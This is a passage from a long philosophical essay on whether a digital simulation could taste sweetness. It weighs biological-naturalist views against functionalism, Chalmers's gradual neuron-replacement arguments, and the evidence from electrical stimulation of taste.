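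Learning doesn't obviously need real chemicals, either, since a program can strengthen the connection between two modelled neurons by changing a number. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a review of Block's article by the blogger SelfAwarePatterns, reports that Block also considered inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but conceded that some electrical synapses can do this too. If chemical synapses matter because of learning or inhibition, they matter because of the role they play, and functionalists can agree with that. Block has yet to find another reason why they would matter. The review uses "Where's the mechanism?" to sum up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's response.

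Block's suggestion would be less plausible if an animal with a purely electrical nervous system learned flexibly and gave up sweet food to avoid injury. He could reply that behaviour does not prove experience, but then his suggestion would be hard to refute or confirm.

If he is right, an ordinary computer could not taste sweetness, find it pleasant, or feel hunger or nausea, because the neurons behind all of these experiences switch between electrical and chemical signals. But his suggestion gives no reason to connect sweetness with any one transmitter. Neurons that respond to sugar use many of the same transmitters as those that respond to quinine, so the difference between sweet and bitter must come from something else.

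### Rhythms of ions across cell membranes

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) proposes a different candidate, the brain's large, slow rhythms. Ions move back and forth across neurons' membranes even in amounts too small to set off an impulse. When this happens in step across many cells, electrodes on the scalp can pick up the rhythm. Godfrey-Smith argues that these rhythms are partly distinct from the firing of individual cells, though each affects the other, and that they probably contribute to experience.

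The rhythms change between sleep and waking, under anaesthesia and with attention, in other animals as well as people. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, and the activity in their brains matched its flicker. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit while the flies were seeing the smaller object. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to that object, and a faster rhythm that the brain produces by itself, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronised with its flicker.

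However, the researchers had manipulated reward, not the rhythm, so the rhythm might have followed the fly's attention without contributing to it. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that many neuroscientists regard such rhythms as a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, and that even pendulum clocks can synchronize. Other researchers have changed a rhythm directly by applying a current to people's scalps, and their volunteers did better on memory tasks. This is better evidence that the rhythms do something, but it concerns memory rather than feeling.

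Block also objects that electric lights expose people to flicker at many frequencies, which could disturb the brain's rhythms, yet people notice no obvious change in their experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and had no answer. Simple rhythms also occur in jellyfish-like animals, which are probably not conscious, so rhythms alone cannot be enough for feeling.

Godfrey-Smith still thinks they matter, and his reason starts from what experience is like. A person is aware of many things at once. Someone eating chocolate late at night may notice its sweetness, smell and texture while also feeling tired, rather full and in a good mood. He calls this combination an experiential profile. He thinks that if the brain has large patterns of activity that the senses, the body and mood all alter at once, this would help explain why experience has this form. On his view, sweetness and its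 pleasantness would both be changes to a single pattern, which may be why they are so hard to separate when a person is eating.

A program could also keep one large set of numbers that every input altered, and the numbers would have the same form. Godfrey-Smith replies that the rhythm has to be physically present in the machine, not only calculated. He thinks an artificial system might have real rhythms if its parts included something like cell membranes, with sizes and shapes that affected how the rhythms continued. The system would not necessarily need to be alive or contain the same materials as a brain.

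His proposal would therefore exclude every part of taste from an ordinary digital simulation because of moving charges, not because of any particular molecule. It would face a serious problem if researchers disrupted the rhythms in someone's gustatory cortex without much changing how the neurons fired, and sugar still tasted just as sweet and pleasant to that person.

### Metabolism and staying alive

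A cell uses glucose and oxygen to make ATP, and it uses much of that energy to maintain itself by replacing its proteins and repairing its membrane. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tried to show how subjective experience could arise from thinking and sensing that are part of a living body's metabolism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes metabolism and self-production central to his case that only living things can be conscious.

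Seth begins with predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its guesses. Someone biting into a strawberry expects it to be sweet and revises the guess if it is sour. The brain uses predictions about the inside of the body mainly to control it. A fall in blood sugar below the expected level, for example, can lead an animal to eat. Seth thinks this explains why visual experiences are mostly about what is there, while emotions feel good or bad.

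The sweetness of a food indicates what is in the mouth, while its pleasantness depends on what the body needs, as it did for Cabanac's volunteers. Seth's account therefore explains pleasantness, hunger and nausea more directly than it explains sweetness. It gives a reason why sugar should feel good to a hungry animal, but not why sugar should taste sweet rather than salty.

Regulation alone would not require living cells, since a thermostat regulates a room. Seth adds that living things regulate themselves at every level. Each neuron has to keep itself in working order, and this may affect how it signals. He cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that neurons fire some impulses to prevent harmful by-products of metabolism from building up. If they are right, nobody can cleanly separate the brain's signals from the chemistry that keeps its cells alive.

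#### The free energy argument

Seth finds a deeper connection in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Free energy here is a quantity in statistics:

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here s is the signal that arrives, and p(s) is its probability under the organism's model of the world. The term −ln p(s), called surprise, is large when the signal was improbable. D measures how far the organism's guess about the signal's cause is from the best guess it could make. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise.

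An animal's model might count a fruit as equally likely to be ripe or unripe. Ripe fruit gives a strong sweet signal 80 per cent of the time and unripe fruit 20 per cent of the time. The probability of a sweet signal is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and when one arrives, the surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The best guess is now an 80 per cent chance that the fruit is ripe. If the animal keeps its guess at 50 per cent, D is about 0.22 and F is about 0.92. Changing the guess to 80 per cent brings D to zero and F down to 0.69. To lower F further, the animal has to act, for example by going to a tree where it knows that all the fruit is ripe. A sweet signal there has a probability of 80 per cent and a surprise of about 0.22.

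An organism also has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits. If its model predicts that they will stay within those limits, acting to reduce surprise also keeps it alive. Seth suggests that reducing F in perception and managing energy in metabolism may be, in some physical sense, the same process. That would tie feeling closely to the chemistry of life, but he acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the connection is.

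The arithmetic needs no metabolism, since anyone can do it on paper. Seth accepts that predictive processing can run as an algorithm, but he thinks that in a living brain it is a continuous physical process and that the algorithm is a poor copy. In support, he cites Landauer's principle, among other results. The principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. It applies to computers as well as brains, so it doesn't show that the processing has to take place in something alive.

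#### Could a simulation include the body?

A programmer could give a simulated brain a simulated body with a stomach, blood sugar and hormones, and could make the simulated neurons stop working when their modelled ATP ran out. A simulated person who had not eaten would then look for food and, as far as anyone could tell from their behaviour, enjoy finding it.

Seth's position implies that simulating metabolism would not be enough, because simulated metabolism sustains nothing. If modelled ATP falls to zero, the program may mark a neuron as dead, but the computer keeps running. If someone cuts the power, the simulation stops no matter how much sugar is in the modelled blood. The computer depends on an electricity supply that is unconnected to the modelled processes, while a living neuron depends on its own metabolism.

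A functionalist can answer that the simulated neuron does depend on its simulated ATP, and that it may not matter that the computer doesn't. Seth rejects this reply because it assumes that computation is enough for experience. But his own answer needs a further premise, that a process can produce feeling only if it maintains the actual material it runs on. He has shown that this is true of brains, but the argument that it must be true of everything that feels depends on the disputed link between metabolism and perception.

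Seth allows that a robot could have real needs, such as keeping its battery charged and its joints intact, even though it would not produce its own parts. If such a robot would still lack feeling, then self-regulation is not enough and feeling also requires self-production. Seth gives less reason for this stronger requirement, since sugar seems to be pleasant to a hungry person because the person needs energy, not because their cells build their own membranes.

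People on dialysis or with mechanical heart pumps rely on machines for part of their bodies' regulation, and they can still taste their food. This counts against any claim that feeling requires the body to do all its own regulating, but not against Seth's claim about cells, because the patients' neurons still maintain themselves. Neurons that stopped doing so would soon stop signalling too, so it is very difficult to remove metabolism from a brain while leaving everything else in place.

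The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed a more specific link, which Seth discusses. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that make most of its ATP, maintain a strong electric field across their inner membranes. Lane suggests that these fields contribute to conscious states and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate the fields. Mice with certain mitochondrial defects are unusually sensitive to anaesthetic gases, which fits this proposal. But changing a single building block in a receptor for the transmitter GABA makes mice much less sensitive to the anaesthetics propofol and etomidate, which suggests that those drugs act mainly at synapses.

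Gardels (2026) titled an article about Seth's views *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth thinks that all experience grows out of the regulation of a living body. If he is right, a digital simulation would lack sweetness as well as hunger. He does not think that everything alive is conscious or that life has to be based on carbon, and he says that his case may be wrong altogether.

### Direct contact between the body and the nervous system

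The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives the body's chemistry a more direct role in feeling. In a 2021 article, *Interoception and the Origin of Feelings*, Gil Carvalho and Damasio point out that many of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the internal organs lack the fatty insulation of faster fibres, so chemicals in the surrounding fluid can affect them along their length. The barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the nervous system is also missing or weak in a few places.

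Damasio thinks this makes hunger or nausea unlike the sight of a chair. A chair is separate from the brain that represents it, but when someone feels sick, the nervous system represents the body it belongs to, and the two continually change each other. He regards this two-way contact as part of the feeling itself, not just a way of getting information to the brain.

Nausea fits his account well. The area postrema, a small brainstem region next to where the taste nerves end, lacks the usual blood-brain barrier. Its neurons respond directly to toxins and hormones in the blood and can cause nausea and vomiting. Hunger also involves hormones that reach the brain through the blood, such as ghrelin from the stomach. Sweetness fits much less well, since a person can taste sugar without it touching a neuron in the brain.

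Brain damage can remove the ability to recognise tastes but leave a preference between them. Damasio, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues studied a man who could not recognise tastes after extensive damage that included the gustatory cortex. He drank sugar water and salt water with apparent pleasure when he had them one at a time, but he strongly preferred the sugar water when he could compare the two, even though he did not know which was sweet. This preference in his behaviour does not establish what he felt.

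On a narrow reading, Damasio's proposal would mean that a simulation could not feel hunger, nausea or perhaps part of the pleasantness of food, but it would not rule out an experience of sweetness. Damasio, however, argues that feelings about the state of the body are the foundation of all consciousness, so a being without them would not experience sweetness either.

Seasickness is a problem for any claim that nausea requires a toxin or hormone to act on exposed neurons. It begins with conflicting signals from the eyes and inner ear, even when the person has eaten nothing harmful. But levels of some hormones rise during seasickness, so this evidence is not decisive. A critic can also accept that a hormone touches the neuron but argue that only its effect on the neuron's activity matters. A simulation could include that effect. Damasio would then need to show that the contact contributes something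 to feeling beyond that effect.

On Damasio's account, feeling requires a vulnerable body in close contact with its control system, but the body need not be flesh. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, so that the robots would have to look after themselves. They thought such machines might come to have something like feelings. A program that only modelled such a body would not meet Damasio's requirement.

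### Computation that cannot leave its medium

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes and that computation may produce consciousness. But they think the brain's kind of computation cannot be separated from the material that performs it. Their summary in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) describes three features of this kind of computation.

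The brain's computation combines discrete events, such as impulses, with continuous changes in voltage and chemical concentrations. It has no clear division between software and hardware, because events in ion channels, single cells and whole regions all affect one another. The need to save energy has also influenced how it works at every level. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* attributes the continuous changes to the fluid material that brains are made of.

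A digital simulation can only approximate continuous changes, but shorter time steps reduce the error, as they did for the integrate-and-fire neuron. Unless tiny errors matter to experience, approximation is a reason to build a better simulation rather than to think that simulations cannot feel.

Researchers can investigate whether the brain lacks a division between levels. Seth describes measures of whether a system's large-scale behaviour is closed, meaning that knowing the finer details adds nothing to predictions about it. For example, programmers can predict what a working program will do without knowing about individual transistors. If the chemistry inside each cell added nothing to predictions of the firing patterns in the gustatory cortex, that would count against Milinkovic and Aru. If it did improve those predictions, a simulation would have to include the chemistry, perhaps in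 enormous detail, but this would not show that the chemistry had to be real.

Milinkovic and Aru think it has to be real, or at least that some physical system has to work in the same way. They say this system need not be biological. According to SelfAwarePatterns' review *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), Lau has asked why anyone should believe this about consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as controlling movement. The brain uses continuous voltages, many interacting levels and very little energy to move an arm, but a digital controller can really move a robotic one.

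The three features describe how the brain does everything, including the many things it does without any experience. They do not explain why someone feels sweetness rather than bitterness. A likely reply is that moving an arm is something a system does, whereas tasting is something it feels, a contrast Seth draws between intelligence and consciousness. But this contrast does not explain why feeling in particular should depend on the three features. If the proposal is correct, an ordinary computer cannot taste anything or have any other experience.

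### Schwitzgebel on the burden of proof

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two claims that biological naturalists often conflate. The first is that ordinary computers will never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal, because those abilities depend on something like metabolism. The second is that a computer might match all of them and still feel nothing, because it would lack some fine-grained underlying process. He reads Godfrey-Smith as closer to the first claim and Searle as closer to the second, and thinks Block explores both.

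A defender of the claim about abilities has to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers cannot realistically have it. Schwitzgebel argues that if frogs are conscious, the defender has to say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and general mental organisation. He accepts that computers are still poor at acting in a complicated physical world, but he sees no reason in principle why they should stay that way. Abilities connected with taste seem no harder, since a program can already associate a flavour with later illness and avoid it, or give food a higher value when its energy store is low.

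Such successes do not refute the other claim, but Schwitzgebel thinks it has an awkward consequence. Two systems could learn, plan, cooperate and describe themselves equally well while only one of them was conscious. Consciousness would then make no difference to any ability that psychologists normally connect with it. He does not rule this out, but he thinks anyone who asserts it should have to argue for it.

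Schwitzgebel also argues that if intelligent life has evolved many times in the universe, it has probably done so in many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with human chemistry were conscious. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, which he wrote with Jeremy Pober, develops this argument. He asks why a biological naturalist who accepts that some other materials could support consciousness should exclude silicon chips.

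Seth could reply that evolved aliens, unlike computers, would presumably have some kind of metabolism and have to keep themselves alive. He also considers biological naturalism no more speculative than the view that the right computation is enough, because every known conscious being is alive. Schwitzgebel (2026) is not confident of the opposite view either, and argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts do not know whether consciousness depends on biological processes that silicon could never replicate.

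The argument from aliens is much stronger against the claim that feeling needs particular molecules. An alien whose brain used another substance in place of noradrenaline might still enjoy its food. Block explicitly allows for different ions, Seth for life without carbon, and Milinkovic and Aru for non-biological materials. Noradrenaline and other neuromodulators do affect how people taste things, but none of these proposals gives a reason to think that only those substances could do so.

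## Replacing neurons with silicon one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and asks when the person's experience would change. Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the sweetness of sugar. He argues against the view that something could be organised exactly like a conscious brain and still feel nothing because it is made of the wrong material.

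Chalmers describes a system's organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. A copy has to match a brain in enough detail to determine everything the person would say or do in any situation, and he thinks matching it neuron by neuron would probably be enough. He accepts that one can imagine, without contradiction, a perfect silicon copy that feels nothing, but he claims that such a copy is very unlikely in the actual world.

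### The taste vanishes, fades or stays

Suppose that a woman called Ruth is sipping sugar water and says that it tastes very sweet. The surgery goes like this.

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip. Tiny sensors convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital form. The chip works out what the neuron would have done and sends the same electrical and chemical signals to its neighbours.
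2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so neither has to release a transmitter for the other.
3. The surgeon carries on, and also replaces the glia, the brain's supporting cells, if their activity affects the neurons. Chemical signals remain only where chips meet living tissue.
4. No neurons are left. The chips still receive signals from Ruth's tongue and control her muscles.

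If every chip does what its neuron would have done, Ruth behaves the same way throughout. She calls the water very sweet, picks out the sweeter of two glasses and asks for more. A critic who thinks she tastes nothing at the end has to explain what happened to her experience of taste during the replacement.

Ruth's taste of sweetness might have vanished all at once. In that case, replacing a single neuron out of roughly 86 billion took her from full sweetness to nothing, and the surgeon could turn the taste on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. If the surgeon replaced the neuron in stages, replacing a few molecules would be enough to remove the taste. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this, and that any particular point for the jump would be arbitrary.

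The taste might instead have faded. Halfway through, Ruth would taste only a faint sweetness and feel no difference between honey and syrup, yet she would sincerely describe an intense sweetness and tell the two apart every time. When people fall asleep, their attention and speech fade along with their experience, but Ruth would be alert and sensible while being wrong about almost everything she was feeling. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the taste would stay.

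Searle described a more frightening possibility, in which a patient finds that he is going blind as the silicon spreads. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to this alarm. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in a contented person, and Searle presumably did not think that the chips were having the frightened thoughts. This is a good reply to Searle's story, but it does not address the version in which Ruth's taste fades and she believes that all is well.

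Ruth still says "sweet", but this doesn't prove that she still tastes sweetness, because the surgeon chose chips that would make her say it either way. The argument depends on the general claim that people who are rational and paying attention are usually right about what they are tasting.

### Switching between two tastes

The fading argument shows at most that a silicon Ruth would taste something. Sugar might still taste to her the way salt tastes to other people. If so, she would not be badly mistaken at the halfway stage, because she would still feel strong tastes and differences wherever she reported them. Chalmers has a separate argument against this possibility, called dancing qualia.

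If the surgeon replaces Ruth's brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the taste noticeably, because sweet and salty are so different. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that tenth and installs it beside the living tissue, with a switch that connects one or the other to everything else. Flipping the switch changes the taste in Ruth's mouth, and flipping it back restores the old taste. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she does not pause, frown or remark on the change. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that an attentive person could miss it. The same argument would also count against the view that silicon makes a taste faint or absent.

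Chalmers keeps the circuit small because, if the switch controlled half the brain, a critic could say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. The argument does not rule out differences too slight to notice, or changes in a taste that Ruth is not paying attention to. Chalmers thinks a theory that allowed only these exceptions would be arbitrary.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in a brain change all the time while its functions stay much the same. If a change of material could alter experience without altering function, the taste of sugar might change from moment to moment without anyone noticing. A biological naturalist can answer that new glutamate replaces old glutamate, and that only the kind of molecule matters. Chalmers says function is the only principled place to draw the line, but a line between kinds of molecule is not obviously less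 principled.

In the 1990s, Chalmers considered the switching argument stronger than the fading one. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

### Can a chip do everything that a neuron does?

Both arguments assume that a chip can match every effect a neuron has on the rest of the brain. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts this because the brain's signalling and metabolism are closely linked. ATP, for example, is both a fuel and a messenger. Glia release substances that affect nearby neurons, and some branches of a neuron release transmitter locally without involving the cell body. Nitric oxide, a gas that neurons produce, passes through membranes and acts inside other cells.

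*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* adds that each neuron has tens of thousands of ion channels with different sensitivities, and that the timing of its signals depends on the length of its branches, which can grow and shrink. A forum post, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, mentions the electric field around active neurons, which influences their neighbours without a synapse. A chip that did all this would need stocks of neurotransmitter, a way to make more, and parts that could move, so it might have to be nearly a neuron.

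A functionalist can reply that the chip has to match only the effects that influence the rest of the system. Neurons are pinkish grey, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to their colour, so the chip can be any colour.

Nitric oxide is a harder case. A chip among living neurons has to release the real gas, because the neurons' internal chemistry responds to it. Once the surrounding cells are chips too, a digital message to every chip within the gas's range could have the same effect. Real molecules are therefore needed most while much of the brain is still alive, and by the end only at the border with the body. But the argument works only if Ruth functions normally at every stage, including those where the chips have to do the most chemistry.

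The reply also requires more than it seems to. Cao argues that a neuron's outputs should include changes inside it, since these alter how it responds later. A chip that matched Ruth's neuron for one sip might no longer match it a week later if it had not tracked the slow changes by which a neuron learns. It could track them by simulating the chemistry, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computation. The chip would have to simulate far more than that, in real time and in very little space.

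#### How close does the match have to be?

Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. A signal may arrive a millisecond late, or a few more ions may cross a membrane, so two systems can only be more or less alike in what they do. He expects the small differences to accumulate as the surgery goes on, and sees no reason to assume that experience would stay the same. Even if Ruth noticed nothing when the switch flipped, someone measuring her closely enough would find a difference.

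Chalmers has replied that the same neuron would not respond identically twice, so a chip only has to stay within the neuron's own range of variation. We can test this with the integrate-and-fire neuron, which fires every 27.7 milliseconds by the exact equation but every 28 in a program with one-millisecond steps. Suppose a living neuron follows the exact equation, but its intervals vary at random by about a tenth. After 100 impulses, or about three seconds, a chip running this program would be 27 milliseconds late. The neuron's own randomness would typically have shifted its timing by 28 milliseconds, so an observer could hardly tell the two apart.

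However, random shifts partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of impulses, while a constant lag adds up with every impulse. After 10,000 impulses, which take less than five minutes, the chip is 2.7 seconds late, while the typical random shift is only 0.28 seconds. An engineer could fix this error with shorter steps, and fresh signals from the tongue would keep resetting a real neuron's timing anyway. But an error within the noise at any one moment can still build up. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about living neurons. Their activity constantly changes the rules by which they respond, so comparing a single operation misses what happens over time.

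Such differences may still not matter to taste. Ruth's brain on Tuesday is not a perfect functional duplicate of her brain on Monday, yet sugar tastes sweet to her on both days. If a chip-filled brain differed from the original by no more than that, the critic would need a reason to think that its differences mattered and the ordinary ones did not. Godfrey-Smith himself says that his objection does not rule out a computer reproducing everything that matters much.

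#### If no chip can match a neuron

According to Chalmers's principle, two systems with the same organisation have the same experience. He does not think the principle would be refuted if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because then no silicon system could have a brain's organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, a student essay, objects that the principle would then be trivial, since it would mean only that two brains with the same structure in the same state feel the same.

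This would count against a digital simulation of Ruth because the simulation failed to reproduce what her neurons do, not because it contained no real noradrenaline. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* accepts that probably only a biological neuron can match another so closely, and that humanlike experience may need humanlike machinery. It denies that this rules out other kinds of experience in other materials. A silicon Ruth only roughly like the original might therefore taste something when she drank sugar water, though perhaps not what Ruth used to taste.

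### Can someone be wrong about a fading taste?

People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients who have gone blind, usually after damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see and describe things that are not there. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Ruth reasons as well as she ever did. Block responds, according to Mogensen, that the processes Ruth uses to examine her experience are misfiring, so something is wrong with her too. Chalmers counts her as healthy because she functions as before, but the dispute is over whether good function guarantees accurate knowledge of experience.

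Healthy people also make mistakes about flavour. Many older people whose sense of smell has weakened rate it as normal until someone tests it. In 2010 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues reported a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams and chose one. The researchers secretly swapped the jams, then asked the shoppers to taste their choice again and explain it. Across this test and a similar test with teas, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring what they had rejected.

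These cases weaken the claim that rational people reliably notice changes in taste, but they differ from Ruth's. The older people fail smell tests, which Ruth would pass. The shoppers were comparing a taste with a memory and had no reason to expect a trick. But Ruth could pay attention to the sweetness while the surgeon flipped the switch and would still notice nothing.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find even that absurd. He argues that introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. Ruth can report a change only if something different reaches the parts of her brain that produce reports, and the surgeon has made sure that nothing does. Chalmers can fairly say that a mind whose experience changed without its judgements changing would be very strange.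 But the evidence that the two change together comes from ordinary brains, in which a change of experience usually changes the signals as well, and nobody has observed a case in which the material changed and the signals did not.

#### Other ways to lose the taste

Some critics defend a sudden loss. Mogensen discusses a proposal by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez, who use the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

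Here H is the vividness of an experience, and L is a quantity that falls as the number of active neurons falls. Vividness settles where the right-hand side of the equation is zero. At L = 0, a vivid experience settles at H = 1. As L falls to −0.25, the settled value declines only to about 0.71. Below that, vividness can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could extinguish a fairly vivid taste even though the laws involved contain no jumps. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows this equation. Even if it did, H would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, and the equation alone doesn't determine how quickly.

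Mogensen's own answer to Chalmers is that the taste need not be definitely vivid, faint or absent at every stage. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole living brain. The surgery preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually turning a bronze statue of Aristotle into gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Halfway through the surgery, it would likewise be unclear whether Ruth was tasting the full sweetness or nothing, but she would never taste a faint sweetness. So she would never be definitely conscious but wrong about her experience.

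This answer requires that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny. It also requires holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole. Without holism, the surgeon could start with the neurons that represent taste, and Ruth would see and hear normally but wrongly say that she still tasted sweetness.

If the surgeon replaced only Ruth's gustatory cortex, nearly all of her brain would still be alive, and the overall pattern would still clearly be brain activity. Mogensen's holism therefore implies that she would go on tasting the sugar, even though the neurons in that region were gone. A biological naturalist who adopts his answer can deny that an entirely silicon brain would taste anything, but must accept that sweetness does not need living chemistry in the particular cells that represent it.

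### From chips in a head to a program on one computer

Even if Ruth could taste sugar with a silicon brain, a digital simulation of her might not. The billions of chips in her head would all run at once and act on one another, whereas an ordinary computer may update its modelled neurons one after another. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness* treats computer simulation as a separate argument, partly because it is hard to imagine surgeons moving someone into a computer bit by bit.

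Chalmers suggests a way to get down to a single processor. He imagines tiny people doing the neurons' jobs instead of chips. They gradually double up, leaving written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. With chips, one processor would take over the work of two and store both sets of numbers in its memory. Each round of merging would halve the number of processors, so 37 rounds would reduce 86 billion to one. If that processor were fast enough, Ruth would say "sweet" throughout, and Chalmers could ask again whether her taste had vanished or faded.

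This extension also assumes that merging the chips preserves the organisation on which experience depends. Chalmers thinks it can, even if the neurons' states end up as marks on paper, as long as those states still depend on one another in the right way. A commenter in a forum discussion of *How to resist the fading qualia argument* is less sure, because neurons respond to local signals on their own, whereas a program usually has a central loop that triggers each part's updates. Without that loop, the stored states might never change, though the commenter doesn't consider this decisive. Supporters of integrated information theory have a stronger objection, because merging the chips removes the physical connections that matter in their theory.

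A slow processor could not take over from the chips while Ruth was drinking, because it could not keep up with the signals to and from her tongue and muscles. Chalmers says one could instead compare it with a slowed-down version of the original system. This comparison would not rule out that speed alone changes experience, but he thinks it would be arbitrary if it did.

Ruth's chips still receive signals from a real tongue with real sugar on it. A simulation might replace the tongue and sugar with models. If the modelled tongue supplied exactly the same inputs, every later step in the modelled brain would be the same, and a functionalist who located experience in the brain's organisation would expect the same taste. Damasio, who ties feeling to a vulnerable body, could accept a silicon brain in Ruth's living body and still object to this replacement.

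## Tastes and smells produced in people by stimulation

No surgeon has replaced a person's neurons with silicon, but for more than two centuries people have reported tastes when a current passed through the tongue. More recently, some have reported tastes or smells when doctors stimulated the nose or the brain. Many people who think that a simulated brain could feel see this as an answer to the objection about missing chemistry. At its strongest, their argument runs:

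1. A current can make a person taste something when there is no tastant in the mouth.
2. A tastant therefore matters only because it sets off signals in the nervous system, and the taste depends on those signals.
3. The signals are electrical, and all that matters about them is which neurons fire and when.
4. A digital simulation can reproduce which neurons fire and when.
5. A digital simulation can therefore taste.

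Experiments on people can show whether a taste requires a tastant, the chemical that normally produces it. Showing that only the firing of neurons matters is much harder, because an electric current in living tissue triggers chemical reactions as well as nerve impulses. A current applied deeper in the nervous system skips more of the usual chemical steps, so stimulating the tongue provides the weakest evidence.

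### Electric taste on the tongue

In 1754 the Swiss philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer found that two different metals, touching each other and his tongue, produced a taste like iron sulphate. He supposed that the metals vibrated and excited the taste nerves. In the 1790s Alessandro Volta recognised that electricity was responsible. He also noticed that swapping the metals changed the taste from sour to something harsher.

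Doctors now use electric current to test patients' sense of taste, a method called electrogustometry. *Impact of Fungiform Papillae Count on Taste Perception*, a review of taste tests, describes the procedure. The doctor places a positive electrode on the tongue and passes a weak, steady current of known strength. The lowest current the patient can taste is the threshold. Patients usually describe the taste as sour and metallic, or like a battery. A negative electrode produces hardly any sensation.

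Researchers are not sure whether the current excites the taste nerve directly, as the argument from electrical signals assumes. *Enhancing Salty Taste Perception in Stroke Patients via Anodal Electrical Stimulation* describes an experiment with a current of 1 milliamp through the skin of the chin and jaw. It calls the mechanism still largely unknown and gives two possible explanations. The current might excite the nerve fibres, or it might push ions in the mouth towards the taste cells.

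In saliva, a current is a movement of ions. A positive electrode repels positive ions, including sodium ions, which taste salty, and hydrogen ions, which taste sour. If these ions carried all of a 10-microamp current, about 60 trillion of them would move every second. A bare metal electrode can also split water, which produces more hydrogen ions. *Impact of Fungiform Papillae Count on Taste Perception* attributes the sour, metallic taste to hydrogen ions that the stimulus releases, which would mean the patient is tasting a substance.

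Reversing the current gives some support to this explanation. In *Salt taste inhibition by cathodal current*, a negative electrode weakened the taste of table salt and the salty and bitter tastes of other chloride salts, as expected if it drew positive ions away from the receptors. It did not weaken the bitterness of certain other sodium salts, probably because the receptors for that bitterness respond to negative ions. *Galvanic Tongue Stimulation Inhibits Five Basic Tastes Induced by Aqueous Electrolyte Solutions* reports the effect for sweet, sour, bitter, salty and savoury tastes, if the substance breaks up into ions in water.

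Recordings from the taste nerves of rats support the same conclusion. Several salts produced the same maximum response whether researchers rinsed them over the tongue or used a current to drive them in from a solution too weak to excite the nerve by itself. Nerve fibres that responded to a particular salt also responded to the current when a trace of that salt was present. If the current excited the fibres directly, the salt on the tongue should have made little difference.

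A third possible explanation lies between these two. Kashiwayanagi, Yoshii and colleagues (1981), in *Taste transduction mechanism*, recorded from the taste nerves of frogs and treated the fluid supplying the tongue with substances that block calcium channels or bind calcium. The nerve's responses to salt and to electric current both fell, then recovered afterwards. The researchers inferred that a current flows through the taste cell and opens calcium channels where the cell meets the nerve. If so, no extra ions would have to reach the receptors at the tip of the cell, but the cell would still have to release a chemical messenger to excite the nerve.

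These mechanisms could all operate together, and a strong current may well excite nerve fibres too. But electric taste on the tongue is poor evidence that taste can occur without a tastant, since the current may be supplying one.

### Smells from a current in the nose

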